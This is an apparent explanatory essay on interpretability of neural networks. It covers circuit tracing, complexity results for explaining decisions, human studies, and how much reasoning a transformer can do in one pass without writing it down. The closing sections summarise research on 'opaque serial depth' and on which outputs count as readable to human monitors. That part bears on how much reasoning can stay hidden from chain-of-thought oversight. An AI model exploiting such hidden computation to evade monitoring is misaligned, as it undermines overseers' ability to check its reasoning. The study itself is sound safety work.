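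The choice between a memorised entry and a rule based on the helix matters when we want to predict new cases. The entry covers only sums with particular final digits, while the rule would apply to all numbers. An attribution graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers must compare many such graphs to see the general method.

A sparse method may also turn one general mechanism into many special cases. The company Goodfire used transcoders to study how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found a feature that was active only for years ending in a number close to 11, and another that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. An earlier study of the same behaviour had described a less specialised mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues think the features are probably this narrow because training encourages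 transcoders to use few features at a time.

### How complete can an explanation become?

Ameisen and colleagues say that research on circuits should aim for units that people can interpret, joined by connections that hold for every input. Their own graphs don't meet this goal because each is valid for only one prompt. They expect better stand-ins for a model to explain more of its behaviour, but they leave open whether progress will come from gradual improvement or a radically different way of dividing up the network.

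In the 2025 overview, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath expect a patchwork of approaches instead. They compare the study of language models to biology, where molecular biology and ecology use different concepts to answer different questions, and neither replaces the other. They consider existing methods imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. The replications they describe give this some support. For example, attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, also show both a path through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

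Both views still leave a great deal unexplained. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding of how AI works inside lagged far behind progress in what it can do. In Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared them to tomato plants, which a gardener can grow without knowing how they work. Developers of the newer methods don't claim to provide a complete picture either. Gurnee and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens as an approximate and incomplete view of what they call the workspace.

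Another obstacle is that even sound features can be mislabelled. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check how a feature responded to every pair of numbers in the range they studied, and they found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on example texts. They had labelled one as representing sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Nobody can list all the possible inputs for most of what a language model represents, such as the many kinds of harmful request, so a similar mistake would be much harder to notice.

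## Is depth itself what makes networks hard to understand?

When someone mislabels a feature in a language model, the network's depth may be the cause, but so may its billions of parameters, inputs that mean little on their own, or information spread over many units. These properties usually occur together, so it is easy to blame depth for difficulties that the others may cause.

Depth and difficulty of understanding can occur separately. A linear model that classifies photographs from a million pixels has a million weights and no hidden layers. Each weight has an exact meaning, the effect of one pixel's brightness, but that isn't what people want to understand. Superposition, which also makes networks hard to understand, needs only one layer. Depth can also make a network easier to explain. The ten-layer network that computes a zigzag with 20 hidden units can be described as folding a line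 ten times, while describing its equivalent with one hidden layer means listing more than a thousand bends.

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from depth, we would ideally vary only the depth. The strongest formal evidence that depth contributes to the difficulty comes from complexity theory, where we can pose the same question about different kinds of models.

### Three questions about a decision

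Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one kind of model more interpretable than another if a computer can answer questions about its decisions with less work. Their models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. Suppose a lender computes

score = 3 × job + 2 × home + savings − 2 × debt,

where each input is 1 or 0, and accepts anyone who scores at least 3. An applicant with a job, a home, savings and no debt scores 6. We can ask three questions about this decision:

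- **Smallest change.** How few inputs would have to change to flip the decision? No single change takes the score below 3, but losing both the job and the home lowers it to 1, so the answer is two.
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** How few of the applicant's inputs guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? The answer is again two, because someone with a job and a home scores at least 3 even with debt and no savings.
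- **Counting completions.** If we fix some inputs, how many combinations of the others lead to acceptance? For someone with a job, it is 6 out of 8.

The first two questions are easy here because the effect of each input doesn't depend on the others. We can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision and work down from the top. This method can fail when a network has a hidden layer. In the exclusive-or network with both inputs at 1, changing either input flips the output, but changing both leaves it unchanged.

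Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model. The first is the perceptron, a weighted sum with a threshold, like the lender's. The second is the multilayer perceptron, an ordinary network with hidden layers, here of ReLU units. The third is the free binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and no path through it tests the same variable twice. The researchers also considered the simpler task of checking whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason.

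| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if some method always finds the answer in a time that grows only as a power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, we can quickly check a proposed answer. In the smallest-change problem, for example, we change the proposed inputs and run the model. But nobody knows a method that always finds such an answer quickly, and most researchers believe there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, the answer "no" is quick to check, since a single counterexample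 shows that a proposed reason is not sufficient.

In a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed answer requires a hard search. To confirm that ten inputs out of a hundred are a sufficient reason, we have to rule out a counterexample among the 2⁹⁰ combinations of values for the other ninety. A #P-complete problem requires counting the solutions rather than finding one, which researchers believe is harder still.

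Multilayer networks are at least as hard as the other models in every row, which supports the common view that they are less interpretable. The table doesn't settle whether trees or linear models are easier, because finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard even for ordinary decision trees, and counting completions is hard for perceptrons. A computer can efficiently approximate the count for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for a multilayer network.

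### Do more layers make it worse?

The table compares networks that have hidden layers with models that have none. It can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results for multilayer networks already hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer measure. An applicant may only want to hear about changes to a small number of inputs, at most k. Known methods can solve some NP-complete problems in about 2ᵏ times as many steps as the size of the problem, and 2ᵏ is only 1,024 when k = 10. For others, every known method has a running time in which the problem's size is raised to a power that grows with k. Trying every set of ten inputs out of a thousand, for example, would take about 2.6 × 10²³ attempts.

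Complexity theorists sort problems of the harder kind into a series of classes. The series used here is based on circuits of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Deeper circuits define later classes, and theorists assume that each class contains problems harder than any in the class before it. Under this assumption, Barceló and colleagues prove that for every whole number t, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks with 9t + 27 layers than for networks with 3t + 3. When t = 1, for example, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

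This result does concern depth, but it is too coarse to show whether a 20-layer network is harder than a 6-layer one, or how much longer the question would take to answer for the deeper network. It also assumes a limit on the number of digits in the weights. Theorists already believe that the question is intractable for the six-layer network, even for small k.

### The search for circuits

These questions concern only inputs and outputs, while much of the research on language models looks for circuits inside them. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) extended the analysis to multilayer perceptrons and a range of problems about their circuits. One is to find a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as the whole network. Others are to find units that change the output when we remove them or replace their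 activations with those from another run.

Many of these questions are intractable, even for a single input. A network with 300 hidden units has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ possible circuits of ten units, whether the units form one layer or thirty. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, checking a single candidate may require a search through the inputs as well. Adolfi and colleagues also show that many questions stay hard even if we accept an approximate answer.

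They find that sufficient reasons are hard to find even in a network with a single hidden layer. Barceló and colleagues argue that hidden layers make explanation harder, and that each further set of layers makes it harder again. These results support the first claim much more than the second.

Some more modest questions are tractable. A computer can quickly find the units that are active for every input on one list and inactive for every input on another, since it only has to run the network on both lists. It can also find a working circuit with at least one necessary unit. We can picture this as removing units one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary units.

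### What worst cases leave open

To prove such a problem hard, a theorist shows that networks can encode some other hard problem. For the smallest change, Barceló and colleagues encode the problem of choosing a few points in a graph so that every line touches at least one of them. A fast method for explaining all networks would therefore also solve this problem for all graphs. But a network trained to recognise dogs was not built to encode a graph problem. Programs often solve large practical cases of NP-complete problems, and trained networks may or may not turn out to be similarly manageable.

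A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that never occur, such as a one-room flat with nine bathrooms. For multilayer perceptrons, *Hard to Explain* (2024) found that the problem stays in the same complexity class even when only realistic inputs are considered.

Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that their definition captures what people mean by interpretability. Their ranking depends on which questions we ask, and all of theirs are about single decisions rather than a model's general behaviour. More importantly, a computer can answer a question easily even when no person could follow the model. For example, it can quickly find the smallest change to the input that would alter a perceptron's decision, even if the perceptron has a million inputs.

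### Working through a model by hand

The common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not was the target of Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He distinguishes several things it could mean:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
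- It has algorithmic transparency if we understand how training behaves, for example whether it always reaches the same solution.

Linear models clearly have more algorithmic transparency than deep networks, but one hidden layer is enough to lose it. Whether linear models are easier for a person to simulate depends on their size. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person will only work through so many operations, however they are arranged.

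A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second, a person would need more than 4,400 years to do them all. A linear model with 70 billion weights would take just as long. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019) points out that even multilayer perceptrons with a few dozen units can have too many connections for a person to step through.

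In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability on 1,000 people. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a handful of hidden units. A worksheet led them through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. They had to calculate the model's yes/no output for one input, then work out what it would be after a small change to that input. The table covers the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried to answer correctly. Guessing would get half the answers right on either task.

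| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did worst on the network, and their answers about it on the changed input were not distinguishable from guesses. Depth may be the reason, since the network was the only model with a hidden layer, but it also took many more operations. Slack and colleagues found that people took longer as the number of operations rose. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations for decision trees, but not for logistic regressions or networks. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the researchers say they can't tell whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures.

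The trees are a useful comparison because their depth varied while the type of model stayed the same. In one example, an input that reached an answer at depth 5 needed 17 operations, and one that reached depth 10 needed 32. Longer paths made the task harder, but every extra step in a tree is also an extra operation, so this study doesn't separate the effect of doing more operations from the effect of having to do them in order.

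### Opacity to a person and opacity to a computer

Philosophers call the problem with the 4,400-year calculation epistemic opacity. Paul Humphreys, who studied computer simulation, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person doesn't know all its elements that are relevant to knowledge. The opacity is essential if human nature prevents people from ever knowing them all. By this definition, the linear model with 70 billion weights is as opaque to us as the language model.

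But the linear model is easier to summarise. A computer can list exactly how much each of the ten most important inputs contributed to a prediction, and those contributions don't depend on the other inputs. If a few inputs dominate, that list is enough to understand the prediction. A deep network generally can't be summarised this way, because the contribution of one input depends on the rest. Both models are too large to read in full, but Barceló and colleagues' results add to Lipton's argument by showing that these interactions also make the network hard to summarise.

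Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes between knowing the algorithm a system follows as a whole, knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened in a particular run. Developers of a language model have the code and can record every number in a run, but they don't know the algorithm that the weights implement. They can see that a layer multiplied one list of numbers by another without knowing that this step retrieved the capital of Texas.

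A deep network can sometimes be summarised simply. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* notes that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being easy to simulate. Its method penalises a network during training if imitating it takes a large decision tree. The trained network can keep its layers, and people can use the tree to follow its behaviour approximately.

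### Does seeing the whole model help?

We might still expect a small linear model with visible weights to be useful in a way that a deep network is not. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, who predicted New York flat prices with the help of a linear model.

In the first experiment, researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four saw a model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary flats. So any difference between the four groups on these flats came from how the researchers presented the model.

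After ten practice flats, participants saw twelve more. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People with the visible two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary flats, where the model was more accurate than the participants.

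The last two flats tested whether people could catch a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they greatly overvalued an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

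Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those with visible weights corrected the model's mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. In the first two experiments, people with eight visible weights also made the largest errors on ordinary flats, both in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating prices.

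None of the models had a hidden layer, so we can't infer from the experiments how people would cope with a deep one. The experiments do show that a person can see the complete calculation and predict its result, yet still miss an obvious flaw. This weakens the assumption, used to argue against depth, that people would understand a model well enough to supervise it if its steps were few and visible.

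Explanations of more complex models have had mixed results in similar tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five methods by whether they helped people predict a model's output. Only two clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, helped with tabular data, and a method based on typical examples helped people predict how a change to the input would affect the output. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

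### Are deeper layers less readable?

If depth itself made networks hard to understand, we would expect units further from the input to be harder to interpret. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for units in image networks that match human concepts. They assembled pictures in which people had marked 1,197 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. For each unit, they took the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and measured how much these overlapped with the regions marked for each concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the area covered by one or both. This is a lenient threshold, though they report that other thresholds rank the networks in the same order.

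They also had people judge the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People agreed with an earlier description of what the unit detects for 59 per cent of units in the first convolutional layer, 49 per cent in the second, and 76 per cent in the fifth, which is the last. The first layers mostly detect colours and textures, while detectors for objects and parts appear later. So the deepest of these units were the easiest to name, probably because people have more words for things than for textures.

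Comparisons of whole networks also offer some evidence that depth helps interpretability. Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors in deeper designs such as ResNet than in AlexNet. This evidence is weaker because the networks differ in much besides depth, and because the score counts the distinct concepts in a layer, so a layer with more units has more chances to match one.

Later work gives no reason to expect units to become easier to interpret as networks become more accurate. In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a unit and asked which of two other images would also activate it. They tested nine vision models and found that people did no better with larger models or with models trained on more data. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the 2014 network in which Olah and colleagues traced the curve and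 dog circuits.

*Network Dissection* describes an experiment that made a network's units harder to interpret without changing its depth. Suppose one unit detects cats and another detects dogs, so a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a dog produces (0, 1). If we rotate these by 45 degrees, a cat produces (0.71, 0.71) and a dog produces (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit now responds equally to both animals, but no information is lost, because the next layer can undo the rotation. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation of this kind to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent.

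The rotated network has the same number of layers and gives the same output for every image. Its large loss of readability comes entirely from how the layer distributes its information among its units, not from depth or from what the network can do. A method that looks for directions rather than single units could in principle recover what the rotation hid, which is part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders.

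These results fit a distinction the philosopher Florian Boge drew in 2022 between not knowing how a model computes its output and not knowing what it has learned from the data. We know exactly how the linear classifier of photographs computes, but we can't tell from its million pixel weights which property of the pictures it relies on. With a dog detector in a deep network, we may know roughly what the unit responds to before we know how four layers of weights produce that response. Depth mostly makes it harder to know how a network computes, while knowing what it has learned depends more on whether its inputs and units correspond to anything people have a name for.

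### Should we use simpler models instead?

If a shallow model is easier to examine and just as accurate, there is little reason to use a deep one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions developers should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones. She reasons that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it. She also finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data has meaningful variables, such as a person's age or criminal record.

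Her best-known example is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, so the comparison is as much an argument against secrecy as against complexity.

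Visible rules can also reveal a mistake that accuracy scores don't show. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. In the data, these patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. A doctor who sees asthma listed as reducing the risk can object, though the experiments with flats suggest that we shouldn't count on doctors to do so.

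The usual reply is that some tasks have no accurate shallow model. For photographs, speech and text, the inputs are pixels, sound pressures or tokens, and a model has to compute the useful variables from them. Depth separation theorems prove that for some functions a shallow network would have to be enormous. A network that large would be no easier to understand than a deep one. However, these theorems are about artificial functions, and the evidence from practice is mixed. Shallow networks could imitate deep ones on a speech task, but imitating them on small photographs took several convolutional layers.

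Developers can also do most of the early computation themselves and feed the results to a linear model. Lipton objects that this only moves the difficulty into the inputs. In work on medical records, he and his colleagues found that linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent network only with heavily engineered inputs, which made it unclear what a weight meant. Weights can mislead even when the inputs are simple. A model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also includes age, because older people are more likely to be vaccinated and more vulnerable to flu. Lipton also warns that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could hinder better care.

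Rudin's argument is strongest where the variables already have names and someone has tried a simple model and measured how much accuracy it loses. It also allows for deep models. Her group has built image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training pictures, and they show the matches to the user. A person can check whether the matched beaks look alike. But the networks still measure likeness using many layers of learned features, so when two patches match for no visible reason, the user still has to ask what those layers compute.

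## How much can a language model work out before it writes?

When a language model writes out its reasoning, people can read some of its intermediate results without a probe or an attribution graph. But the model produces each token with a forward pass, and it need not write down what it computes inside that pass. The amount of reasoning that can stay out of the text therefore depends on how much the model can compute in a single pass.

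### Why each pass has a limit

In a transformer with 80 layers, layer 30 works on what layer 29 produced at the same position in the text and at earlier positions. Information can move to later layers and later tokens but not back to earlier layers, so it goes through at most 80 layers before the model produces a token, however long the prompt is. If the model computed something useful at layer 60 for an earlier token, only layers 61 to 80 can use it at later positions.

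After a model writes a token, the next pass takes that token as input at the first layer, so a result that took 80 layers to compute can go through another 80. After 1,000 tokens, the path from the question to the latest token can include 80,000 layers.

Only the token passes from the top layer back to the bottom, and it carries little information. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, chooses from 262,144 (2¹⁸) possible tokens, so each token can carry at most 18 bits, while the residual stream at one position holds between 1,152 and 5,376 numbers, depending on the model. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write out the results it will need later, possibly over several tokens.

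### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Theorists study this limit by letting the input grow while the number of layers stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth is fixed and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number, all in one step, however many inputs it has.

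The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have a limited number of bits, proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. That is enough to record a position in the text. Threshold circuits can do one layer's arithmetic on such numbers in a fixed number of levels, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth. The assumption matters because theorists had already shown that transformers with unlimited precision could carry out any computation.

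Parity is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can count. Tracking objects is harder. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of moves that each rearrange them. Counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to find where each cup ends up, because the order matters. Theorists widely believe that this problem is outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the cups through lists of every length. Under a similar assumption, Merrill and Sabharwal's result also implies that no such transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly, or check whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar supplied with it.

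According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰. Real models store numbers in 16 or 32 bits, however long the text, which can tighten this limit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that transformers with a fixed number of bits can only compute what fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can. Håstad showed that such circuits of manageable size can't even compute parity.

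Yet Li and colleagues also report that a single layer is enough for parity in practice. This is compatible with the theorem, which implies only that a given model must fail once the input is long enough. The theorem doesn't specify that length, and Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their own result leaves open what transformers can do with short inputs.

### Shortcuts through parallel work

For the cups, the theoretical limit may never matter. Two consecutive moves amount to one rearrangement, so we can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 moves and 20 for a million. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer model could in principle handle 2⁴⁰ moves, about a trillion, which is far more than fit in any prompt.

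Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, found a similar shortcut for chains of lookups. Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom: Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, Cleo to Dev, Dev to Eva. The obvious way to find who is four links above Ana is to do four lookups in a row, but the model can do it in two rounds of copying. It gives each person an entry that points to their boss, then each entry copies what it finds in the entry it points to. Ana's entry now points to Cleo, two links up, and Cleo's points to Eva. Each round doubles the distance, so a second round takes Ana's entry to Eva.

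They proved that a transformer can follow k links this way with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Six layers are enough for sixteen links, for example. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computers is true, narrow transformers can't do much better, because the number of layers has to grow in proportion to log k.

Trained networks also learned the shortcut. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers to follow links through strings of 100 letters, where each letter links to the one that came after its previous occurrence. Networks with four layers learned to follow up to four links, those with five layers up to eight, and those with six layers up to 16, as the formula predicts. Their attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate results in the proof. These were small networks trained only on this task, so we can't assume that a general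 language model learns the same method.

The doubling method also needs every link to be available from the start. When a question depends on facts stored in the weights, a model can't, for example, look up John Lennon's spouse until it has worked out that the question is about Lennon. This may partly explain why the models in *Hopping Too Late* often failed with only two links.

Some calculations have no known shortcut. In iterated squaring, we square a number, keep only the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeat. If we start with 3 and divide by 1,000, we get 9, 81, 561, 721 and 841. When the fixed number is the product of two large unknown primes, nobody knows how to get the thousandth result without working through the ones before it. A model with 80 layers would run out of layers long before it reached that result.

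Li and colleagues trained transformers on this problem, on rearrangements like those of the cups, and on computing the output of a given Boolean circuit. The transformers succeeded with written steps once they had more than a few layers, but without them they needed a great many layers or failed.

### What written steps add

In theory, the benefit of writing intermediate steps depends on how many the model may write. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out this relationship for inputs of n tokens.

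| Written steps | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Follow any process with a fixed number of states, such as the moving cups |
| Proportional to n² | Also find out whether one-way links lead from one point to another |
| Any power of n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, and no others |

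A few written steps therefore help little. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no specific problem for which a logarithmic number would make a difference.

The proof that longer chains help uses a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. In the next pass, the transformer adds up all the movements so far to find the machine's place on the tape, uses attention to find the last symbol written there, and works out the next step. So t steps of the machine take t tokens. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual form of normalisation, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

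Li and colleagues proved a similar result for Boolean circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, if it can write about T tokens. It writes the value of one gate at a time, looking up that gate's inputs among the tokens already written. It therefore needs only enough layers to compute one gate, however deep the circuit is.

Layers and written tokens can also replace each other. Sanford and colleagues showed that a transformer with one layer can follow k links if it writes a number of tokens proportional to k, and that it needs at least k tokens unless it is very large. Their six-layer transformers followed 16 links without writing any tokens.

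*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that a transformer can always solve more problems if it's allowed enough additional written steps. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.1 steps but not with any number proportional to n. The proof relies on a classic theorem that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, so the theorem also applies to transformers, but directly only for very large increases, such as from t steps to t⁹. The paper then shows that if a small increase didn't make any new problems solvable, a slightly larger one wouldn't either, and so on up to t⁹, which would contradict the theorem. Unlike the claim that fixed-depth transformers can't track the cups, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

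### Counting the steps in a pass

None of these theorems gives a figure for a particular model. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, because long chains of steps must pass through written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how long a chain of steps can run between those tokens. It treats the whole run of a model as one large circuit and marks the points where people can read what passes through. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing.

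One step is either an operation that combines two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, or a function of a single number, such as ReLU. Adding n numbers in pairs therefore takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. (In the theory of TC⁰, one gate can take any number of inputs, so long sums don't add depth there.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output.

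| Part of the network | Consecutive steps | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add in pairs, add the two sums, apply ReLU | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add in pairs, add the two sums | 3 |

The total is 9, although most people would say that the network has two or three layers.

The calculation for the Gemma 3 models treats every token as a readable point and gives the depth of one pass for the longest text each model accepts.

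| Model | Layers | Depth of one pass, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might do the same thing. The length of the text has little effect on them. For the smallest model, doubling the text adds only 8 steps, because most of its layers use at most the last 512 tokens and the other four need two more steps each.

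Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that estimates depth automatically. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than those calculated by hand. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have lower depth than models that use them all. The program estimated a depth of 4,096 for their example of a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the example had only 28 layers, which alone would account for about two thirds of the difference, and they calculated its depth for a much shorter text.

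### A second way to count

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, changed both what counts as a step and which points count as readable. Their steps can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. Multiplying two activations by their weights, adding the results and applying ReLU is then one step instead of three. The small network above has a depth of 1, because everything it computes is a function of one number.

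The difference is smaller for real models. Sheffield and colleagues calculated 1,954 steps for Gemma 3 1B, less than half Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure of 4,490. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only if both figures come from the same method.

For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, S is the number of tokens in the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 4 stands for a layer's four successive multiplications by learned weights, each of which has to add up roughly d numbers or a small multiple of d. The term with S comes from adding up contributions from all the tokens. The 17 covers the comparison of queries with keys and various smaller operations.

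Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 13 and 17, so each layer takes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, and the whole pass takes 80 × 86 = 6,880 steps.

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters but adds only 320 steps, an increase of less than 5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps by this measure. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if past trends continue, depth will double only every three to four years.

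A model can have a high step count without being able to do more reasoning in a pass. Each of the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, runs two normalisation procedures of 100 steps each, for a total of 12,200 steps. But each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can do hardly any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure. Counting ordinary layers may also mislead, since many late layers seem to refine a guess rather than build on earlier results.

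### What counts as readable

The choice of readable points affects the result far more than the choice of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice to whoever uses the measure but suggest two tests. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through a point. The second is whether training pushed the model to imitate human text there, or to produce text that people would approve of, with only weak pressure towards anything else.

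Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. They count a point as readable if it meets the following conditions:

- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added new kinds of output without a meaning from that training.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else, such as another network's activations.
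- Training doesn't send derivatives back through that point from later parts of the computation.

The two approaches differ on models that feed a weighted mixture of several possible tokens into the next pass instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the mixture readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, while Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never received such mixtures when it was trained on human text. If our 80-layer model passed on 1,000 mixtures in a row, its depth would be 6,880 by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rule and almost 7 million by Sheffield and colleagues' rule. Designs that loop their layers or reason in activations can increase depth in similar ways.

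Neither approach guarantees that people will understand what they read. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. They accepted this so that the measure wouldn't depend on how training turns out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a readable result doesn't explain how the model got it. If a model writes "The answer is 8" and then "The answer is 7", we know it changed its answer but not why.

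### How well do models answer without writing?

Depth limits how many steps a model can take in a row. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested what language models can do within that limit. They gave models many kinds of problem, most with single-token answers, and had them answer without a chain of thought. Each problem came with an estimate of how long a person would need to solve it. They fitted a curve to how a model's success rate falls as that time increases. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches 50 per cent.

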